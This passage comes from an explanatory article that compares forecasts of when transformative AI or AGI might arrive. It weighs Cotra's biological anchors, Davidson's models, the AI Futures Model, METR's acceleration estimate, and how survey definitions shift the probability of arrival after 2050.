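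The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this could not offset their more pessimistic forecasts for the other inputs. Her limits on the total algorithmic gain still applied, so faster progress only reached the same thousandfold improvement sooner. Replacing Cotra's inputs with theirs moves the date when the medium-horizon training run becomes affordable from about 2045 to about 2080.

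The two sets of inputs aren't fully comparable. The tournament asked about retail chip prices, but according to Cotra, big companies pay a half or a third of that. Its question on algorithms covered only image recognition up to 2030. Hadshar tried assuming slower algorithmic progress because that task is so narrow, and the results hardly changed.

The 80 percent also differs from the superforecasters' own view. The rerun implies about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75 percent, using the 15 percent growth threshold. The demanding definition explains part of that gap, but the superforecasters also seem not to have accepted Cotra's framework, in which enough compute leads directly to transformative AI.

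### The inputs against the record

Some forecasts of the model's inputs soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that a developer had spent more on a single training run than the $35 million the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. It also estimated that a dollar bought more computation than either the superforecasters or Cotra, in 2020, had predicted. Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, but in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* she judged the tournament's forecasts for 2024 and 2030 to be badly wrong.

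The fullest comparison is in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. It draws on an analysis by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. The table gives the doubling and halving times above as yearly growth factors.

| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters | Recent estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
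| Computing per dollar | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.3× | 1.1× | 2.6×, including longer runs |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2–1.4× | 1.5× | 3.0× |
| All combined | 2.1–2.5× | 2.0× | 10.7× |

Cotra expected spending to rise fastest before 2025, so the first column understates what she predicted for the early 2020s. Astral Codex Ten says she expected overall growth of 3.6 times a year in that period, and finds her close on both spending and prices. Her biggest error was on algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress because a transformative task would be broader and harder to optimize for. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.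 She had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

For the years after 2050, her limits matter more than the growth rates. If the recent rates continued from her 2025 starting point, but spending still stopped at 1 percent of US output and algorithms still improved no more than a thousandfold, spending would reach its limit in about 2031. The medium-horizon run would become affordable in about 2041, only four years earlier than with her own inputs. By 2050 a developer could afford about four times as much raw computation as in her original forecast. That is a small change relative to distributions that span many factors of ten, so the 54 percent would fall by only a few points.

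If algorithms can keep improving without a limit, the same run becomes affordable in about 2034. The evidence favors this faster case. If efficiency tripled each year, it rose 243-fold between 2020 and 2025, which is past the hundredfold limit for the two anchors that need the least compute. At that rate, it would pass the thousandfold limit for the medium horizon in another year or so. Progress on present-day language models may not carry over fully to a transformative one, but limits that the field has overtaken within six years are a poor basis for a forecast about 2050. The 54 percent is therefore too high on the model's own logic. The 80 percent is worse because it combines the same limits with spending forecasts that proved wrong almost immediately.

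### Do the anchors mean anything?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that knowing how much computation brains do is of little help in estimating how much a machine built on other principles would need, and that the calculation would become irrelevant once researchers found a new approach. By analogy, engineers could not have predicted when the airplane would arrive by measuring the energy use of birds. He expected earlier dates than Cotra did because people would look for better methods if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s.

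In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky argues that most of this criticism attacks assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra didn't predict that developers would build transformative AI by scaling up 2020 methods, and she allowed for other routes in her caveat about late dates. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses that critics pointed out to him but defends the model as a way to set bounds, reasoning that if brute force would produce transformative AI by some date, cleverer methods should produce it no later.

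On that reading, 54 percent is roughly an upper limit on the probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint better than it fits the use of the figure as a best guess. The probability could still be higher, because the figure doesn't account for war, regulation or a shortage of suitable training data. So far no new approach has made the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that AI has continued to improve fairly predictably with compute, though Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late.

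The opposite worry is that compute will stop getting cheaper. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model is mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, continues indefinitely. With enough decades of exponential growth, even a repeat of evolution becomes affordable. In the worked example, if prices stopped falling in 2035, the medium-horizon run would cost close to $5 trillion even after the full thousandfold gain from algorithms, and 1 percent of US output would not cover that until about 2125. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has such background conditions and that developers now seem likely to reach AGI before chips stop improving. That is a good answer for anyone who accepts early dates, but it doesn't address the cases in which AI arrives late, when a halt in chip progress would matter.

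*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's price forecast is too optimistic. It also objects that she used a single value for each future trend in prices, spending and algorithms, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about those trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, called the model overconfident because it used single values. Using ranges instead would have shifted probability toward both the 2020s and the next century. The figure for 2050 would have changed much less, because 2050 was close to the median, where uncertainty in the two directions roughly cancels out.

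Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation in nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra's report*, points out that evolution also needed a world for those animals to live in, and that simulating one could raise the total by many orders of magnitude. This undermines the anchor as an upper bound. But Cotra deliberately kept her estimate high in other respects, for example by not reducing the enormous populations that natural selection used, and training environments could be much simpler than nature. The dispute hardly affects the probability of transformative AI arriving after 2050, because the anchor has a weight of 10 percent and nearly all of that already lies after 2050.

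The horizon lengths matter more, and there is some evidence about them. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they are not transformative, which counts against the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten also doubts that horizons of years are needed, since people can divide most long projects into parts that take less than a year. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's median, but it does change the tail, because the long-horizon and evolution anchors and the weight on "none of these" account for most of the probability that remains after 2100.

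## What do other models of AI timelines say?

Other timeline models and the forecasts built on them assign between about 6 percent and nearly 90 percent probability to dates after 2050. The highest figure comes from a 2021 model by Tom Davidson, which is based only on how much effort people have put into building AGI and leaves out what AI systems can do. Models that extrapolate computing power or ability give much lower figures, but some have very long tails. In January 2026, two of the best-known advocates of early dates reportedly still gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2160s at the earliest, or never.

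### Counting years of failure

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at Dartmouth College. Since then, this person has learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by a given year.

He starts from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. If every chance of a sunrise between 0 and 100 percent seemed equally likely at the start, the answer is (N + 1) / (N + 2). For AGI, he counts 64 years of failure up to 2020 instead of sunrises, so the chance of another year without AGI is 65/66. The chance of 16 more, through 2036, is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or 80 percent, so the chance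 of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule also implies that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research. He lets the first-year chance, f, take other values. With his preferred setting for how quickly failure should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1 / (1/f + n). The chance that a run of n failures grows to m is

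(1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + m)

To choose f, he considers groups of comparable projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and developments that transformed work and society. He favors values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. With f at 1 in 300, the chance of no AGI between 2020 and 2050 is (299 + 64) / (299 + 94) = 363/393, or 92 percent.

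| Chance of AGI in the first year | By 2036 | By 2050 (derived) | Beyond 2050 (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 32% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 8% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 97% |

Laplace's rule starts from an implausibly high 50 percent yearly chance of AGI, yet it still leaves two thirds of the probability after 2050, because 64 years without AGI cut that chance to 1.5 percent. With f at 1 in 300, those years lower the yearly chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent, so the late dates come from the low starting point. In both cases the yearly chance keeps falling for as long as AGI fails to appear, which produces an extremely long tail. At 1 in 300, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived drops to 10 percent only around the year 5290.

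Davidson measures effort in calendar years, but also in percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast in 2021, so many "trials" would fit into the following 15 years. His middle estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researchers' work and 15 percent with computing power. He gives each version a starting weight of 30 percent and assigns the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can't be built.

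Davidson's combined central estimate is 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's summary of the model adds a figure of 13 percent by 2060. Linear interpolation between 2036 and 2060 gives 11 percent by 2050, which leaves 89 percent for later or never. Davidson's most optimistic inputs give 18 percent by 2036 and 35 percent by 2100, which leaves between 65 and 78 percent for after 2050 or never. His least optimistic inputs leave at least 95 percent.

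These are meant as starting points, to which a forecaster should add everything the person in isolation didn't hear, including what AI systems can do, how quickly they have improved and which steps seem to remain. The odds of AGI by 2050 start at 11 to 89. By Bayes' rule, evidence ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't would raise the probability to 55 percent, and evidence 73 times as likely would raise it to 90 percent. The AI progress of the past few years could plausibly be evidence that strong, so the 89 percent probability of no AGI by 2050 is a poor forecast for anyone who has followed the news since 2021. It is more useful as a reminder that expecting AGI soon requires specific evidence about AI, because the length of the search alone doesn't support that expectation.

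### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

In 2023 Davidson built a very different model, the Full Takeoff Model, which starts from a training requirement like those in the biological anchors model and adds feedback from automated research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a newer model and reviews older ones, Davidson divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. AI can do a fifth of them once it reaches a certain level of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and all of them at a higher level. Automating tasks adds to the research effort, which raises effective compute and so automates more tasks. Each gain in efficiency takes more research than the one before, so the feedback can speed up progress without necessarily making it explosive.

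Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he found plausible. The median training requirement was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Half of the runs reached AGI by early 2043 and 80 percent by 2070, while at least 10 percent had not reached it by 2100. If the share of runs that had reached AGI grew more slowly each year after 2032, then 29 to 41 percent had not reached it by 2050. The corresponding figure in the biological anchors model was 54 percent, partly because that model did not include the feedback from AI automation to AI progress.

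Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating his inputs moves the median from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's later model GATE, which uses much the same method, gives 2034 when every input is at its median. Neither date comes with a probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050. GATE's date could also differ considerably from a median forecast, which would be the middle result of many runs with varied inputs.

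Epoch AI's "direct approach", published in 2023, also tries to avoid using the brain as a benchmark. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing nobody could tell from a person's. If each word of the model's text gives an ideal judge, on average, d units of evidence (measured in natural logarithms) that a machine wrote it, the judge needs about ln(100) / d words for the evidence to reach 100 to 1. That is 460 words if d is 0.01, and 46,000 words, the length of a short book, if d is 0.0001. Epoch uses scaling laws, which are measured relations between compute and prediction error, to estimate the compute needed to make d that small.

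This method rests on the argument that a model could do a scientist's work if its papers were indistinguishable from the scientist's. The resulting compute estimate should be an upper limit, because AI might do the work without imitating a scientist so closely. But a scaling law measured on ordinary text may not hold for long chains of original reasoning. Forecasters also still have to predict spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to turn the compute requirement into a date. Like the biological anchors, the method assigns probability to dates after 2050 when the requirement is large and affordable compute grows slowly.

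### The AI Futures Model

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do. METR, an organization that tests AI models, records how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, such as 80 percent. This length is the model's time horizon. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released a forecasting model that extends the trend in time horizons to an "automated coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI.

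The result depends mostly on two guesses, how long a time horizon an automated coder needs and how fast models' time horizons are doubling. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were three years of human work for the first and 5.5 months per doubling for the second. If the best model can do one-hour tasks, reaching three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had reduced his medians to one year of work and four months per doubling. From the same start, that takes 11 doublings, or 44 months.

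The full model adjusts this trend in three ways. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays the automated coder, and for AI's help with research, which brings it closer. The third adjustment is to assume that each doubling takes less time than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 55 months in total. When Kokotajlo replaced this assumption with steady doubling and kept his other settings, his forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

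Coding is only part of research, so the next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste. The model then traces how AI improves itself until it equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and later becomes superintelligent. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

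In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite time horizon on METR's measure corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method extrapolates the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

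### Why the late dates are so late

According to a reader's summary of their January 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave it the same chance by 2165. They gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and 2028, respectively. The AI Futures Project's own account of the model shows how forecasts like these arise.

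One reason for late dates is that coding itself may be hard to automate. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but his 90 percent quantile was 2085. The model alone had given 2062 for that quantile, and he moved it later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The odds formula from the section on Metaculus, with the 90 percent quantile in place of the upper quartile, gives about a 21 percent chance that even this milestone, which is well short of superintelligence, arrives after 2050.

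The other source is an intelligence explosion that fizzles. Once AI does all the research, its research taste keeps improving, but new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before. The project estimates b for a case in which only research taste improves and computing power stays fixed. If the first doubling takes six months, 20 doublings take less than two years when b is 0.7 and 93 years when b is 1.2.

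The second value is the model's median. With Lifland's settings, successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in the others research taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. Continued growth in compute usually shortens the wait, so 93 years is an extreme illustration. But a small change in b can move the predicted arrival of superintelligence from this decade to the next century, and nobody has measured b for AI systems that do all their own research. Someone who is unsure whether b is above or below 1 will therefore have a forecast with an early median and a very long tail.

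The model also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which would add computing power. Its authors think it underestimates the chance of a takeoff lasting less than ten years, so Lifland raised his probability, from 43 to 60 percent, that superintelligence follows an automated coder within three years. Some simulations run past 2050, but the authors say they wouldn't confidently extrapolate METR's trend for thirty years, so the exact years in the far tail deserve little weight.

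*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, gives January medians of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland) for AI that matches top experts. Combining these medians with the reported 90 percent years in the same formula leaves about 27 percent of Kokotajlo's probability for superintelligence, and 30 percent of Lifland's, after 2050. Superintelligence can't arrive before AI that matches top experts, so its medians could be later, which would raise both figures. The figures are rough because the formula has to interpolate across more than a century.

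Kokotajlo had also written in December that he put a 6 percent probability on there still being no AGI in 2050. The curve Ord described gave a probability of more than 10 percent that AI at the level of top experts would arrive after 2050. The two figures may refer to different milestones, because the project uses "AGI" loosely for the whole group of milestones.

### Revisions through November 2026

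Both men have changed their forecasts often. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by January 2026. The move to later dates that winter came more from corrections to the model than from news about AI. The new model's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was up to five years later than the old model's. Smaller effects from automated research accounted for about two of those years. Slower growth in compute and staff added one year, counting the compute that experiments need added another, and new parameter estimates added the rest.

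Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again in April 2026, because METR's trend was running faster than they had assumed and coding agents had become much more useful. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder became mid-2028 and Lifland's became mid-2030, and the forecasts for AI that matches top experts moved about a year and a half earlier. By August the forecasts were slightly earlier still. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave the automated coder an 80 percent chance of arriving by January 2035, because he thought the model's figure of nearly 90 percent was too confident. That leaves at most a 20 percent chance that it arrives after 2050.

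The largest change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that scores on an index combining many tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterward, 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. If that is right, AI's contribution alone raised the pace of progress to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the earlier rate.

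This was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

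The new forecasts don't include a figure for 2050. They must lower the probability that transformative AI arrives late because coding is hard to automate, since a superhuman researcher can do all the coding. They lower the chance of a fizzle less, because research may speed up now and still run into harder problems later. The January quantiles are probably later than what the group believes today, but "likely in 2027" doesn't imply that hardly any probability is left beyond 2050.

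Other people also shortened their timelines after METR's report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the example of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many skeptics remain.

### Will compute growth slow first?

Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, is among the best-known defenders of decades-long timelines. He argues that developers have increased training compute enormously since the early 2010s, mostly by spending more, and that they can't keep multiplying their spending once a training run takes up a noticeable share of the economy. If AI needs many more increases of that size to gain the abilities it still lacks, the last of those increases will take much longer than recent progress suggests.

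Extrapolating recent growth suggests that the slowdown will come near 2030. At its recent growth rate, spending on the largest training run would reach Cotra's limit of 1 percent of US output in about 2031. Revenue can't keep growing at its recent rate much longer either. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, multiplying by 4.1 each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, by the end of 2031, so by then either AI will have transformed the economy or its revenue growth will have slowed sharply. Limits on chip production, energy and the supply of researchers could bring the slowdown even earlier.

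Slower growth in effective compute after 2030 could delay transformative AI past 2050. If it needed another billionfold increase after 2030, a figure invented for illustration, that would take about nine years at the recent combined rate of 10.7 times a year. If spending grew only with the economy, at 3 percent a year, the combined rate would drop to 4.3 times a year and the wait would be 14 years. If algorithmic progress also slowed from 3 to 1.5 times a year, because researchers had less new compute for experiments, the wait would be 27 years and arrival would come after 2050. People who agree about the next five years can therefore disagree about 2050 because they expect different growth rates after 2030.

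A slowdown in compute growth can also lengthen a forecast's tail without moving its median. Suppose the yearly chance of transformative AI is 15 percent from 2027 through 2031, which puts the median in 2031. If the chance stays at 15 percent, the probability that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2050 is only 2 percent. If the slowdown cuts the yearly chance to 3 percent from 2032 on, that probability is 25 percent.

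Advocates of early dates largely accept the premise. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and progress to slow as a result, leaving aside the effect of automated research. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought that part of the recent acceleration came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He expected that boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. Their answer to Erdil is that AI will do enough of the research to offset the slowdown.

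METR's estimate suggests that AI could speed up algorithmic progress enough to largely offset slower growth in spending, at least for a while. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast, a 3-fold yearly gain becomes 3^1.7, or 6.5-fold. Effective compute would then grow 9.3-fold a year even if spending grew only as fast as the economy, not far below the recent 10.7-fold. But if scarce compute had already cut the yearly gain from algorithms to 1.5-fold, the same speed-up would raise yearly growth in effective compute only from 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold.

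So the dispute depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra computing power. Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with the formula

Y = [½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labor, C is the compute available for experiments, and ρ measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If L and C both start at 1, Y is also 1. If AI then supplies unlimited labor while compute stays fixed, research becomes twice as fast with ρ at −1 and 32 times as fast with ρ at −0.2. Erdil doubts that software research can accelerate very far without more compute, which corresponds to the twofold speedup. The AI Futures Project includes the compute bottleneck in its model, but Lifland thinks companies with abundant AI labor would shift to research that needs fewer large experiments.

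METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, which counts in favor of substitution. But the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence, according to 凤凰网. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI research may be easiest to speed up on tasks like these. And the acceleration happened while compute was growing quickly, so it doesn't show how much AI researchers could achieve after that growth slowed.

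## How much of the disagreement comes from what counts as arrival?

The same group of forecasters can give probabilities for arrival after 2050 that differ by 30 percentage points or more, depending on which event counts as arrival. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the 2023 researcher survey and the Metaculus forecast for general AI. Real differences between the events explain only part of it, because forecasters also give conflicting answers about events that are almost or exactly the same.

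### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers collectively gave a 44 to 49 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive after 2050, and about an 80 percent chance that full automation of labor (FAOL) would. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI and the 774 who answered about FAOL should have held similar views.

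Grace and colleagues report a 10 percent chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, so more than half of the probability lies after 2100. Adamczewski recalculated the curve using their method and found a 20 percent chance by 2051 and an 80 percent chance by 2843.

The typical respondent was even more skeptical. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer gave FAOL a 10 percent chance of arriving within 40 years, or by 2063. On the fixed-years form, the medians were 2 percent by 2043 and 10 percent by 2073. Both forms imply a chance of more than 90 percent that FAOL will not have arrived by 2050. The mean curve implies a lower chance because a minority of respondents thought FAOL quite likely by the middle of the century.

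The median forecast for FAOL was 75 years later than the one for HLMI in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that beat people at every task can also do every occupation made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause, but they suggest four possibilities.

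One possible explanation is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The survey's other answers give this little support. Each FAOL respondent named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77). Researchers also expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 19 before it could write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 before it could prove theorems for top mathematics journals. In 2023, at least, they didn't regard physical work as the main obstacle.

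Some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had replaced their workers, although they were told to ignore adoption. The survey data can't show whether they did.

The third possibility is that respondents expected disruptions to science, which they were asked to rule out only in the HLMI question. With disruptions ruled out, they gave HLMI about a 53 percent chance by 2050. To get from there to the 20 percent they gave FAOL, they would have had to think that a disruption preventing automation until after 2050 was more than 60 percent likely (1 − 0.20/0.53 = 0.62), and few researchers can have believed that.

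The last possible explanation, the order of the questions, seems the most convincing. Before giving a date for FAOL, people forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. After doing this, people will probably date full automation by the hardest job, while those who read "every task" without any examples may think of typical tasks. If so, the FAOL respondents took the word "every" more seriously, and 44 to 49 percent was too low for HLMI as AI Impacts defined it.

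### One figure or two?

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking about the same event, so he pools the answers with equal weight. His combined curve gives 20 percent by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Linear interpolation gives 22 percent by 2050, which leaves 78 percent for later.

That figure reflects both pooling and his use of the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. Averaging the two published curves would put 62 to 65 percent of the probability after 2050. The other 13 to 16 points come mostly from using the median.

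His best argument for pooling is that publishing two results lets readers choose the one they prefer, and in practice they choose the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the preprint, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ a good deal too.

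However, the two questions make different assumptions about disruption, so a pooled figure corresponds to neither. Pooling also hides how much the answer depends on the wording. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". For 2050, the two separate figures are more informative than any average, but only if people quote both.

### AGI, growth and the same growth again

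After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute sent its participants a follow-up survey, which they answered between November 2022 and February 2023. They worked alone and had no reward for accuracy. For this survey, AGI meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. TAI meant the institute's threshold of 15 percent growth in a single year. Hadshar reports these medians:

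| Group (number answering) | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 | Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (78) | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58–59) | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only (23) | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The first two columns show the effect of the definition with almost everything else held constant. If such growth would happen only with AGI, the superforecasters thought it would accompany AGI in about 29 percent of cases (3.8/13), and the experts in about 64 percent (16/25). The definition hardly changes the superforecasters' figure for 2050, though, because they put at least 87 percent on AGI arriving after 2050 and at least 96 percent on TAI doing so.

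The definition can't explain the last column. The survey defined TAI as growth above 15 percent, and any growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. In all three groups it is lower. The AI experts' median was 15 percent for transformative AI by 2070, but only 5 percent for growth above 15 percent by 2100. Some respondents must have given inconsistent answers, because consistent answers would have produced consistent medians.

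The comparison with the tournament itself is harder to interpret. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' tournament medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance that Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2070, compared with 13 percent for AGI in the follow-up. Bostrom might well affirm this once AI matches people at intellectual work, years before cheap robots can replace plumbers. But the definition explains the whole gap only if there is at least a 29 percent chance that by 2070 he has affirmed AGI and AI still can't replace human labor or match the effects of doing so.

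The respondents also differed. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, and they may have been the ones who took AGI most seriously. The growth question was asked both times, so it gives a rough idea of how much the change in respondents matters. The superforecasters' median was 2.75 percent in the tournament, where 34 of them answered, and 3 percent in the follow-up. But the AI experts' median fell from 25 percent among five people to 5 percent among 23. Some of the 29 points could therefore come from who answered, but the data don't show how many.

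### How large an effect counts?

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2026 forecasts on Nate Silver's scale avoid most of these problems, because the same people answered the same question on the same day. Besides the 35 percent chance that AI reaches level 9 (agriculture) or higher by 2040, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that it reaches only level 8 (electricity). Raising the threshold from electricity to agriculture therefore increased the probability that AI won't reach it by 2040 from 30 to 65 percent.

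This difference is easy to miss in arguments about whether AI will be "transformative". In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they can expect AI to change the world a great deal without expecting a second Industrial Revolution.

The 2023 researcher survey also has a question about effects. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI and 30 years after it. The medians were 20 and 80 percent. Combining them with the HLMI curve gives a rough probability that this acceleration will have happened by 2050:

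- HLMI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031, which leaves roughly two decades or more for progress to speed up. Interpolating between 20 and 80 percent gives a 65 to 75 percent chance that it does, which contributes 13 to 15 points.
- HLMI has a further 30 percent chance of arriving between 2031 and 2047. With about 11 years left on average, the chance of acceleration is 40 to 55 percent, which contributes 12 to 17 points.
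- HLMI that arrives between 2047 and 2050 contributes less than one point.

The total probability of the effect by 2050 is 25 to 32 percent, which leaves 68 to 75 percent for later or never. The same population gave a 44 to 49 percent probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) itself would arrive after 2050 or never, which is 20 to 30 points lower than for its effect.

Defining arrival by economic growth further raises the probability that it comes after 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters about AI's future abilities and the US economy. Even assuming the paper's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year from 2045 to 2049, and the median AI expert expected 5.3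 percent. The economists gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent, and the AI experts gave the same chance of growth above 9.3 percent.

So if TAI requires 15 percent growth, people who accept that AI becomes extraordinarily capable by 2030 would mostly still put TAI after 2050, or never. The forecasts don't translate exactly into dates for TAI, because they are for the United States and for a five-year average, which could hide a single exceptional year, and a burst of growth might come before 2045. But these details are too small to explain the gap between 3.5 and 15 percent.

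Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon they thought such AI would exist. Two people with the same date for AGI can therefore differ widely in their forecasts of a growth threshold. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues review, gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

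A shorter article on the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after people began using them widely. They also expected aging populations and slow construction of power plants and data centers to hold growth back. Some of the forecasters who expected the fastest growth thought scientific breakthroughs would outweigh these obstacles. Others doubted that GDP would still mean much in such a world. If they are right, a test based on GDP growth could miss the transformation.

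### Do institutions set the pace?

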